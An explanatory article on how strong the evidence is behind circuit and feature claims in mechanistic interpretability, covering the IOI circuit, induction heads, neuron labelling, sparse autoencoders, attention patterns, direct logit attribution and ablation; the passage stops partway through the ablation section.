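# Standards of evidence in independent circuit and feature studies, 2022 to 2024

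## What a circuit or feature claim says and who was making them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Their findings about language models are mostly claims about features or circuits. A feature claim is that some part of the model represents a property of the text, such as "this word is a name". A circuit claim is that a small set of connected parts carries out one behaviour. Between 2022 and 2024, many of these claims came from nonprofits, mentorship programmes, students and weekend hackathon teams outside the large AI companies. Most of them concerned small models such as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. How credible each claim is depends on the tests behind it, and these tests differ a good deal in what they can establish.

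### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work studies transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a standard layer in a way that comes down to this:

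h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old))

Here h is the residual stream, and Attn and MLP are the layer's two kinds of component. Layers only add to the stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus the contribution of every component (ignoring a rescaling step between layers). This makes it reasonable to ask what one component contributed, and to test what changes when its contribution is replaced.

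Attention heads move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has twelve in each of its twelve layers. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to and including the current one, giving more weight to positions whose keys match better. The head then adds up the values from those positions in proportion to their weights and writes the result into the residual stream. Researchers have to find out separately where a head attends and what it copies from there, because knowing one isn't enough to determine the other.

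The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the list back to the vector's original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits. If the difference is 3, the model assigns one token about twenty times the probability of the other.

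### Features, circuits and the running example

A feature is a property of the input that a researcher believes a neuron or a direction in the model's activations represents. Researchers study directions as well as neurons because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Usage varies, however. Barez and colleagues apply the word to the internal structure itself, and require that its activation both predict the concept and causally affect behaviour related to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of the activations as a feature and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. A researcher who reports a feature is therefore making a causal claim under the first definition but claiming almost nothing under the second.

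A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out one behaviour. The best-known example from these years comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a companion post, Redwood Research summarised the model's method in three steps (find the names in the sentence, drop any that occur twice, output the remaining one) and attributed it to a circuit of 26 attention heads. According to the post, the explanation covers only IOI sentences and does not extend to the model's individual parameters.

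The usual metric for this task is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It is convenient but compares only those two names, so a model can favour Mary over John by a wide margin while giving most of its probability to another word, such as "the". Early versions of the paper were unclear about this. A commenter who had helped with the replies to peer reviewers recalled, in a later review under the Redwood Research post, that the definition became clear only near the end of peer review, thanks to one critical reviewer.

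### Five claims that run together

The IOI paper calls some of the 26 heads "name mover heads" because they seem to copy a name into the prediction. Someone who writes "we found the name movers" could mean any of the following.

1. Response: the component responds to X. These heads attend to names.
2. Importance: the component matters for the behaviour. Without these heads the model is worse at choosing Mary.
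3. Sufficiency: the circuit is enough for the behaviour. The proposed heads still choose Mary when the rest of the model is out of action.
4. Role: each part does what its label says. These heads copy names, as opposed to, say, any noun that came up recently.
5. Generality: the account holds on other inputs and in other models.

Observation is enough to support a response claim, but nothing stronger, provided that the researcher looks at inputs where the component is inactive as well as those where it is active. Joshi and colleagues explain this with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which ranks questions by the evidence needed to answer them: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't answer a question on a higher one. For example, if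 a simple classifier can read a property off a layer's activations, the information is there, but the model may not use it.

Showing that a component is important to a behaviour requires an intervention, usually ablation. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, an average, or its output on some other input, then measures how much the model's performance drops. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing this drop with the drop from ablating random components of matched size. They also recommend testing other behaviours, since a head whose removal damages all of them tells us little about IOI. A small drop is also hard to interpret. The IOI study found heads that compensate when others stop working, so a head can contribute to the behaviour in the intact model and still look dispensable under ablation.

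To test sufficiency, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The result depends on what replaces the ablated parts, and a good score shows only that this circuit is sufficient. Other circuits might be sufficient too, which is why Joshi and colleagues object to moving from "a circuit" to "the circuit". They also use "sufficient" in a weaker sense, for an intervention that is enough to shift the output. A single head can easily meet that standard while being far from able to perform the task alone.

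Role claims are the hardest of the five to support and probably the easiest to make by accident, because researchers name a component early and the name then sounds like a finding. The IOI companion post concedes that someone could have a complete and minimal set of components and still not know what each one does. The name mover label does have supporting evidence. The part of the head that determines what it copies does reproduce names, and the more a head attends to a name, the more strongly it writes that name into the residual stream. A direct test would change only the property named in the label and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that even when a component matters for the behaviour, carries readable information and has an effect that comes and goes with ablation, assigning it a semantic role is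 not justified without matched interventional tests.

Showing that a circuit claim generalizes requires testing it on new material, such as prompts that played no part in finding the circuit, paraphrases, other sentence templates, other training runs and other models. The IOI researchers reported that the logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% across their prompts. They had no good explanation for this and thought the model probably used subtly different circuits for different templates. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Neel Nanda relays Conmy's remark that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, performs the task by chaining MLPs together, while a family of models trained at Stanford all seem to do it in the same way as one another. The choice of task also limits what can be generalized. Redwood called its approach "streetlight interpretability" because the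 team had picked a crisp, rule-like task that it expected to be able to explain, and most of what a language model does may be much messier.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. In this pilot study, the annotators treated verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, though some authors may have meant them informally. The result therefore measures how much the wording invites over-reading, not how many findings are wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for papers that claim a minimal circuit, including evidence of necessity and sufficiency, held-out data, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds. Those items bear on importance, sufficiency and generality, but a circuit could satisfy them all even if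 its parts were mislabelled.

### The starting point in 2022

The work that most of these researchers had in front of them came from a company. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wrote from Anthropic about induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern: having seen A followed by B, they raise the probability of B when A comes round again. The paper's thesis was that such heads account for most in-context learning, the tendency of a model to predict better the more text it has already read. It drew on 34 models and more than 50,000 head ablations, and arranged the case as six lines of evidence:

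1. Timing. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads appear and in-context learning jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error, here the improvement between the 50th and the 500th token). One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, show no such jump.
2. A change of architecture. The team altered the attention keys so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and arrived earlier in deeper ones.
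3. Ablation. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.
4. Examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that fit the strict copying definition also translated between languages or matched abstract patterns.
5. Mechanism. In small models the team could explain from the parameters how the heads work, and why they ought to help.
6. Extrapolation. Large models behaved like small ones on every measure that the team tracked, so perhaps the same explanation holds.

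"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) grades each line of its own evidence. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the overall grade is strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. The paper has no ablations of the full-scale models. The rival explanation it takes most seriously is that other kinds of cooperating heads form in the same period of training and also contribute to in-context learning in larger models.

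The evidence for the five claims is strong on response, since induction heads are defined by a behavioural test on random repeated tokens. It is also strong on importance in small models and on role in the smallest ones. The evidence for generality to large models is mainly correlation and analogy. None of the six lines of evidence includes the sufficiency test described above, in which the induction heads are left running and everything else is ablated. The explicit grading of the evidence was still a useful precedent, and the paper states the aim of making it normal to report indirect evidence even when it is inconclusive.

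Researchers had no agreed way to compare one such case with another. In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* said that researchers had "generally relied on ad-hoc methods to evaluate the quality of interpretations". Its examples included the induction-head ablations and Redwood's own IOI work. To judge a result, readers had to understand both the model's behaviour and the proposed explanation in depth, then use their own judgement. Redwood proposed causal scrubbing, a test that swaps every activation that a hypothesis implies can be swapped. Even after Redwood introduced causal scrubbing, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues found in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, opens with much the same observation about how researchers compare new methods with old.

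### Who the independent researchers were

Redwood was the most organised of the independent groups. Over the winter of 2022–23 it ran REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, a paid research sprint in Berkeley. It planned to take 30 to 50 people and did not require interpretability experience. Participants were meant to explain behaviours of small models and state their explanations in a form that causal scrubbing could test. Redwood's staff thought that the lack of a clear standard of evidence had been a big obstacle to dividing such research among many people.

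SERI MATS, now called MATS, pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers for a few months. Its winter 2022–23 cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to its *Winter 2023* page. About a fifth of the next cohort's projects were in mechanistic interpretability (MATS's *Summer 2023* page), and 52% of presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability research of some sort (a MATS retrospective). These two percentages count different things, so they don't give a growth rate. Conjecture, a London start-up founded in 2022 and much smaller than the big laboratories, also published interpretability work online.

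Hackathons also produced circuit and feature claims. According to its event page, the first interpretability hackathon in the Alignment Jam series gave entrants 48 hours over a November weekend in 2022. Esben Kran and Neel Nanda's *Results from the interpretability hackathon* reports 147 sign-ups, about 70 people submitting, and 25 final entries. Kran and Nanda made the final choice of winners. One winning entry, by Alex Foote, trimmed texts that strongly activate a neuron down to the shortest string that still did so. In his published comments, Nanda liked the idea but pointed out that in a GPT-2-style model a neuron's activation depends only on the tokens up to that position, so trimming or changing later words tests nothing. Some hackathon projects later reached a wider audience as forum posts, including "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, which is listed on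 LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page.

Much of this work first appeared on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Posts often opened with an "epistemic status" note saying how confident the authors were and how much time they had spent. Any review took place in the comments. Conference review could be tougher. According to the same later review under the Redwood Research post, the programme chairs asked the IOI paper's authors to write a more critical limitations section and to justify their claims or tone them down.

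The independence of these studies was a matter of degree. The mentors in MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort included researchers from Anthropic. Nanda, who judged the hackathon and mentored nine people at once through SERI MATS, according to The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, had worked at Anthropic on transformer circuits. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Nanda as an independent researcher in February 2023, and MATS's *AI Interpretability* page describes Nanda as leading the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Wes Gurnee, who worked under Nanda in the winter 2022–23 cohort, later joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee* page. The independent studies did not need company approval, but their authors had often learned what counts as good evidence from people who had learned it inside a company.

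They also shared tools, and Nanda made several of the most widely used. EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens, is a software library that lets a researcher read or overwrite any activation in a small model with a few lines of code. The hackathon's starter material used it, and Redwood added features to it for the IOI work. Neuroscope is a website that shows the text passages that most activated each neuron in a range of models. Anyone with a browser could use it to gather evidence for a response claim in a minute or two, while the other four claims required experiments.

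## Top-activating examples, attention patterns and other evidence from observation

### How a neuron gets its label

A Neuroscope page lists the 20 passages from a large dataset on which a neuron reached its highest activations. To label the neuron, a researcher reads the passages and looks for something they have in common. If the neuron peaks on a year in all 20, the researcher calls it a "year neuron". Researchers label directions in the same way. They take the dot product of the direction with the model's activation vector at every token, sort the tokens by the result and read the top of the list.

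The top of the list is a tiny part of what the neuron does. Imagine a neuron that is active on 10,000 tokens in a corpus of a million. The corpus contains 1,200 years, and the neuron's 20 strongest activations all fall on years. Sorting the 10,000 tokens by activation gives this:

| Activation | Tokens | Of which years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 6 to 8 | 450 | 270 | 60% |
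| 4 to 6 | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| 0 to 2 | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 868 | 8.7% |

The top 20 tokens are all years, but they are only 0.2% of the tokens on which the neuron is active, and only 8.7% of that full set are years. If we treat the "year" label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, its precision is the share of years on which the neuron does fire, which is 868 out of 1,200, or 72%. Its recall is the share of activating tokens that the label covers, which is 8.7%. A reader can't learn either figure from the top 20, or tell what the other 9,132 tokens are. If those are prices and page numbers, the right label is probably "numbers", but if they are unrelated to each other, the neuron may have no short label.

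A neuron writes to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, which is some reason to discount weak activations. But weighting each token by its activation (using the midpoint of each band) only raises the years' share to about 17%. Whether the model uses the weaker activations is a causal question that can't be answered from a list of examples.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) plotted activations along one coordinate of a small model's residual stream. Apostrophes made up a large fraction of the most strongly activating tokens but explained very little of the activity at middle and low levels.

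Authors also choose which neurons to show. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so even if only one in a hundred had top 20 examples that fit a clear pattern by chance, an author would have more than 300 to pick from. Before most of the independent work began, Leavitt and Morcos warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that inspecting examples by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like a Rorschach test for the researcher. They advised authors to show where their examples lie in the full distribution and to compare them with a meaningful baseline.

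### The BERT illusion

The choice of dataset can shape the pattern just as much. The best demonstration comes from Google, where Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. They ran 624,712 sentences and passages through it, from four sources:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
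- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 items from a random subset of English Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

For each sentence, the researchers kept the final-layer vector at a special position commonly used to summarize the sentence. The paper calls each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron, although these are not MLP neurons in the sense used so far.

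Neuron 221 is the paper's main example. On the Quora questions, its top-activating sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium or a pilot ramming a German bomber. On the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any of the three lists alone would have justified a confident label.

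To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | They disagreed |
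|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were therefore real, in the sense that people saw them far more often in top-activating sentences than in random ones. But they weren't stable across the four datasets, where each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Randomly chosen directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of the model.

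Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's source. The top-activating sentences for any direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of a direction tend to be close to each other and alike, whatever the direction represents. Third, people read too much into the examples. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

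Outliers are also overrepresented among the top-activating examples for a direction. The most outlying 1% of the Quora questions accounted for 48% of top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted even when the team excluded the most outlying 10% of questions.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The team split each neuron's range into five steps and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across them. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but still well above chance for four datasets at once. A pattern that holds across datasets is therefore much stronger evidence than one tested on a single dataset, and the paper's main advice is to use several.

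It is less certain how far this applies to GPT-style models. The study examined one model, mostly its last layer, with one vector per sentence, and it recommended repeating the work on single tokens and other models. Cunningham and colleagues provided some of that evidence from Pythia-70M, a small GPT-style model. They found the ordinary coordinates of its residual stream no easier to interpret than random directions.

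### What three feature claims offered beyond examples

Miller and Neo's *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (2023), the write-up of a winning hackathon entry, claims that a neuron in GPT-2 large promotes the token " an". Miller and Neo began with a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking something, for which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. They then ran a matching prompt about a lemon tree and copied activations into it from the apple run. Restoring one neuron, number 892 in layer 31, recovered 50% of the difference between the logits for " an" and " a". Restoring the MLP's whole output in that layer recovered 49%.

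"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" used Neuroscope only after activation patching had identified the neuron. The neuron's top examples there were tokens followed by " an", but they covered just 20 passages. The study therefore ran about 10 million tokens through the model and plotted how often the model's top prediction was " an" at each level of the neuron's activation. The share rose with activation, somewhat noisily, until it reached 100%. The study also multiplied the neuron's output weights by the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and " an" was one of a few clear outliers.

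This is good evidence that the neuron promotes " an" across much of its range. The causal evidence is weaker because it comes from a single pair of prompts. Miller and Neo acknowledged that they still couldn't fully explain how the model predicts that a vowel is coming, which was their original question. The same weight-based search also picked out a neuron for " though", but its plot was messy, and its top examples showed that it also predicted " however". When they restricted the search to exclusive matches between neuron and token, the five best pairs all showed strong correlations. Those five were the best of a very large number of candidates, so they are weak evidence about the typical neuron.

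In 2022, Millidge and Black at Conjecture made a broader claim, about directions in the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along each one. They applied it to the weight matrices of GPT-2 medium, converted each direction into scores over the vocabulary and read the highest-scoring tokens. Many lists had an obvious theme, such as fire, journalism or politics. A list of top tokens has the same weakness as a list of top passages, but Millidge and Black also offered several other pieces of evidence.

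The researchers tried random matrices, which gave lists of tokens with no theme. They labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 for each of the 24 MLP layers, counting a direction as interpretable only if roughly 70% to 80% of its tokens fitted. This guards against cherry-picking far better than showing only favourite examples would. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions per layer in three sizes of model, using a second prompt to reject bad labels. Later layers were easier to interpret by both methods. Directions further down the ranking were less interpretable according to the human labels but not according to GPT-3's, which the post calls a major inconsistency. Deleting the "fire" direction from one attention head lowered the probability of "fire" in a suitable prompt more than deleting other directions did, although such edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

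Nobody did the hand-labelling blind, with lists from random matrices mixed in. More seriously, a commenter pointed out that when two singular values are almost equal, the decomposition doesn't fix the two directions, and any rotation of the pair would do nearly as well. Many of the singular values in the attention heads were close together. A sharper control would have been to read the tokens for random directions within the space the trained matrix acts on, since a random matrix doesn't share that space. Later researchers have kept using the approach. *Beyond Components* (2025) looks for separate computations along singular directions inside heads and MLPs, with IOI among its test cases, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the approach to MLP weights.

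The most influential of the three claims came from Cunningham and colleagues, who worked at EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and a student safety group in Bristol. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

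c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one dictionary direction, and the coefficients c state how much of each direction to use. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The hope is that each remaining direction will stand for one thing, where a neuron may stand for several. Besides examples, the paper offered:

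- Label scores, by the automated method described below, for 150 features from each of several sources. Dictionary features beat the model's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical methods (principal and independent component analysis). The advantage shrank with depth and had almost gone by the final layer.
- The same scores recomputed on random text only. All the scores fell, but the dictionary features stayed ahead, especially in early layers.
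- A patching experiment on IOI sentences in Pythia-410M. Changing the model's predictions to match those for a different name took fewer dictionary features than principal components.
- Case studies of single features. For one apostrophe feature, the paper plots the tokens at every level of activation. Most are apostrophes, and the weaker ones are mainly similar punctuation. Ablating the feature mostly lowered the logit for "s", as one would expect if the model uses it to complete words like "let's".
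- The first five features from one layer, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

The first five features are better evidence about the typical feature than the apostrophe case is. To find the apostrophe feature, the team ran a sentence containing "don't" and looked through the features most active on the apostrophe. They rejected one that mainly read an unusually large coordinate of the residual stream and another that handled names like O'Brien. The feature they chose stays inactive on many apostrophes, and the dictionary has others for "I'll" and "don't". The case study establishes that the dictionary contains clean features, but not that the dictionary as a whole is clean.

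The dictionary also leaves out information that is evidently useful to the model. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 25 to 40.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

One remedy for the problem with the year neuron is to sample from every level of activation. Four tokens from each of the five bands would include about seven years out of 20, too few to support calling it a year neuron. Miller and Neo's plot and the apostrophe histogram are both versions of this approach. Another remedy is to have annotators judge real and random sets without knowing which is which, as in the BERT study. Neither scales well to tens of thousands of features, so researchers turned to language models to write and grade the labels.

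Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and independent researchers quickly adopted it. Given passages that strongly activate a neuron, one model writes a short label. Another model uses only that label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This tests the label's predictions, which a gallery of examples does not do.

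OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which would have been enough for an author who wanted to show only good labels. *Automated Interpretability* (2024), a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht, gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer singled out for comparison.

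Even a high score can mislead because of how scorers pick the text. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no strong activations. Scorers therefore often mix top-activating passages with random ones. Cunningham and colleagues use five 64-token fragments of each kind.

For the year neuron, suppose each of the five top fragments contains one year with an activation of 9.5. The 640 tokens will include about six others that activate the neuron, with an average activation of 2.5. A model that predicts 9.5 for the five years and zero for everything else gets a correlation of about 0.96. This assumes that the sample contains no year that fails to activate the neuron, which would be true of about four samples in five. The label therefore gets a nearly perfect score although it covers less than a tenth of the activating tokens.

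Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels of 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the label.

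The labels, which came from the top 0.6% of all neurons, had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. They were wrong about a third of the time when they implied that a neuron would fire, and they missed half of the cases in which it did. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". The labels did contain information, since they scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while random pairings of labels and neurons scored zero.

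Two details of the test may make the labels look somewhat worse than they are. The test counts any activation above zero as firing, so it penalizes labels for missing activity that might be too weak to matter. Within the group, the original score barely correlated with the new measure (−0.1), but every neuron in the group had already scored above 0.8, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear.

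Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons that the labels identify. They wrote tasks that depend on a concept, such as changing a verb's tense or naming a country's capital, and swapped the activations of neurons with relevant labels between prompts. Except for numbers, this changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons did. Swapping neurons chosen only because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences changed the answer much more often. Part of the failure may come from using individual neurons as the unit of analysis, since the team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

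Researchers later tried to make the scoring test harder. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, pointed out on its blog that random text is a weak source of counterexamples. If a feature responds only to "stop" after "don't", a random passage will rarely show that the label "stop" is too broad. A passage with "stop" in another context would, and text that activates similar features is a good place to find one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scores that take less compute, including one based on intervention, and gave advice on writing labels that hold in more contexts. It found autoencoder features much easier to interpret than neurons, even when only the most active neurons on each token were kept. That supports the comparison Cunningham and colleagues had made on a small scale.

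### Random models, random features and dictionary size

A feature can pass all of these tests without reflecting anything the model learned. Text itself has structure, and a network with random weights preserves some of it. For example, if the token "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, some direction in a random network's activations will respond to it, and "the word Tuesday" will be an accurate label for that direction.

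In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder by giving a model passages with certain tokens marked and having it judge, from the feature's label, whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a different random vector every time it appeared, which also destroyed the structure of the text.

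Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a handful, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The usual score does not measure this difference, because a feature for one word and a feature for a complicated idea can both have accurate labels.

This weakens the 2023 claim less than it first seems to, because the gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, where Cunningham and colleagues measured their label scores. But all their baselines were other ways of choosing directions within the same trained model. They did not test a model with random weights, so we can't tell from their scores alone what the model learned and what was already in the text.

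Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values. In another they let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. A score of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The results don't show that ordinary dictionaries are random, because the second version still leaves some room for learning.

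The same team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so that it could check whether autoencoders recovered them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all from the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. All four reconstructed the data about equally well, explaining 71% of the variance.

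The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same model. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others were much the same as features already there. Many features of a large dictionary also broke down into combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, decomposed into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A researcher may well be right that a direction responds to Einstein, but this doesn't show that Einstein is one of the model's basic units, because a dictionary of a different size might have produced different features.

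### Reading attention patterns

Researchers can label attention heads in a similar way. They plot each head's attention weights as a grid for a few prompts and see, for example, that one head attends to the previous token and another to names.

An attention grid shows a head's weights but not the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token of the text, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on "Mary", where it has length 5. The two contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. "Mary" seems unimportant on the grid, yet most of the head's output comes from that token. This matters in practice because heads in trained models often put most of their weight on the first token.

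By the middle layers, the residual stream at a word's position also holds information that earlier heads have added from elsewhere in the text. In the IOI circuit, some heads attend to the second "John" and carry forward the fact that the name is a repeat, which other heads had written there. Someone looking only at the attention pattern would probably guess that these heads were copying "John".

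Attention patterns are more convincing evidence when the researcher sets the scoring rule in advance and chooses text that rules out easier explanations. Olsson and colleagues' test for induction heads used random tokens repeated in the same order. A head that attends to the token that followed the current one in the earlier copy can't be relying on grammar or familiar phrases. Scoring every head on the same text also makes it harder to pick a prompt that favors the researcher's claim.

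### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution deals with the output side. Since the final vector is a sum of contributions from every component, and the model computes each logit as a dot product with that vector, the logit difference splits into a sum as well:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = Σᵢ cᵢ · (u_Mary − u_John)

Here cᵢ is component i's output at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the vectors the model uses to compute the two logits. The formula treats the final rescaling step as fixed and omits constant terms. The arithmetic is exact, and one run of the model gives a figure for every head and MLP, so the method is a quick way to find heads that write an answer directly to the output.

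Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. A head that affects the answer by changing what later heads do may score near zero. A later component can also counteract what an earlier one wrote, and this may have happened with the " an" neuron. Miller and Neo first used the logit lens, a related method that computes logits from the residual stream after each layer. It showed a big jump towards " an" at layer 31's MLP, as if that MLP were solely responsible. But patching the MLP's output recovered only 49% of the logit difference. When a commenter on *We found an neuron in GPT-2* asked about the mismatch, the reply was a guess that a later MLP pushes towards " a" in the lemon prompt and that the patch does little to stop it.

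*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al., 2023) gives a clear case of the method misleading in a small four-layer model. A head in the first layer writes to the residual stream, and several heads in a later layer consistently remove what it wrote, perhaps to free up space for other information. Suppose the first head's output adds 2 to some token's logit and the later heads subtract 2. Direct logit attribution would show the first head supporting the token and the later heads opposing it, even though nothing the first head wrote survives to the output. Ablating the first head would barely change the token's logit, because the later heads would then have nothing to remove.

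## Ablation scores: how much performance a circuit keeps

Unlike direct logit attribution, ablation captures how later components respond to a change, because the rest of the model runs as usual afterward. Researchers often summarize the result as one number, such as the 87% that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported for its IOI circuit. That number depends on the circuit, what replaced the missing components, and how the team averaged over prompts.

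### What replaces a missing component

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but zero isn't a neutral value, because later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt. The replacement is a value the model produces, but it carries information from that prompt. For example, if the other prompt is about Susan, a head that copies names will write "Susan".

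Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and a researcher wants to remove this signal from a true statement. Replacing the activation with 3, the average over both kinds of statement, favours neither answer. Resampling it from a false statement lowers it by 2. Setting it to zero lowers it by 4, which pushes the model twice as far towards "false" as a real false statement would.

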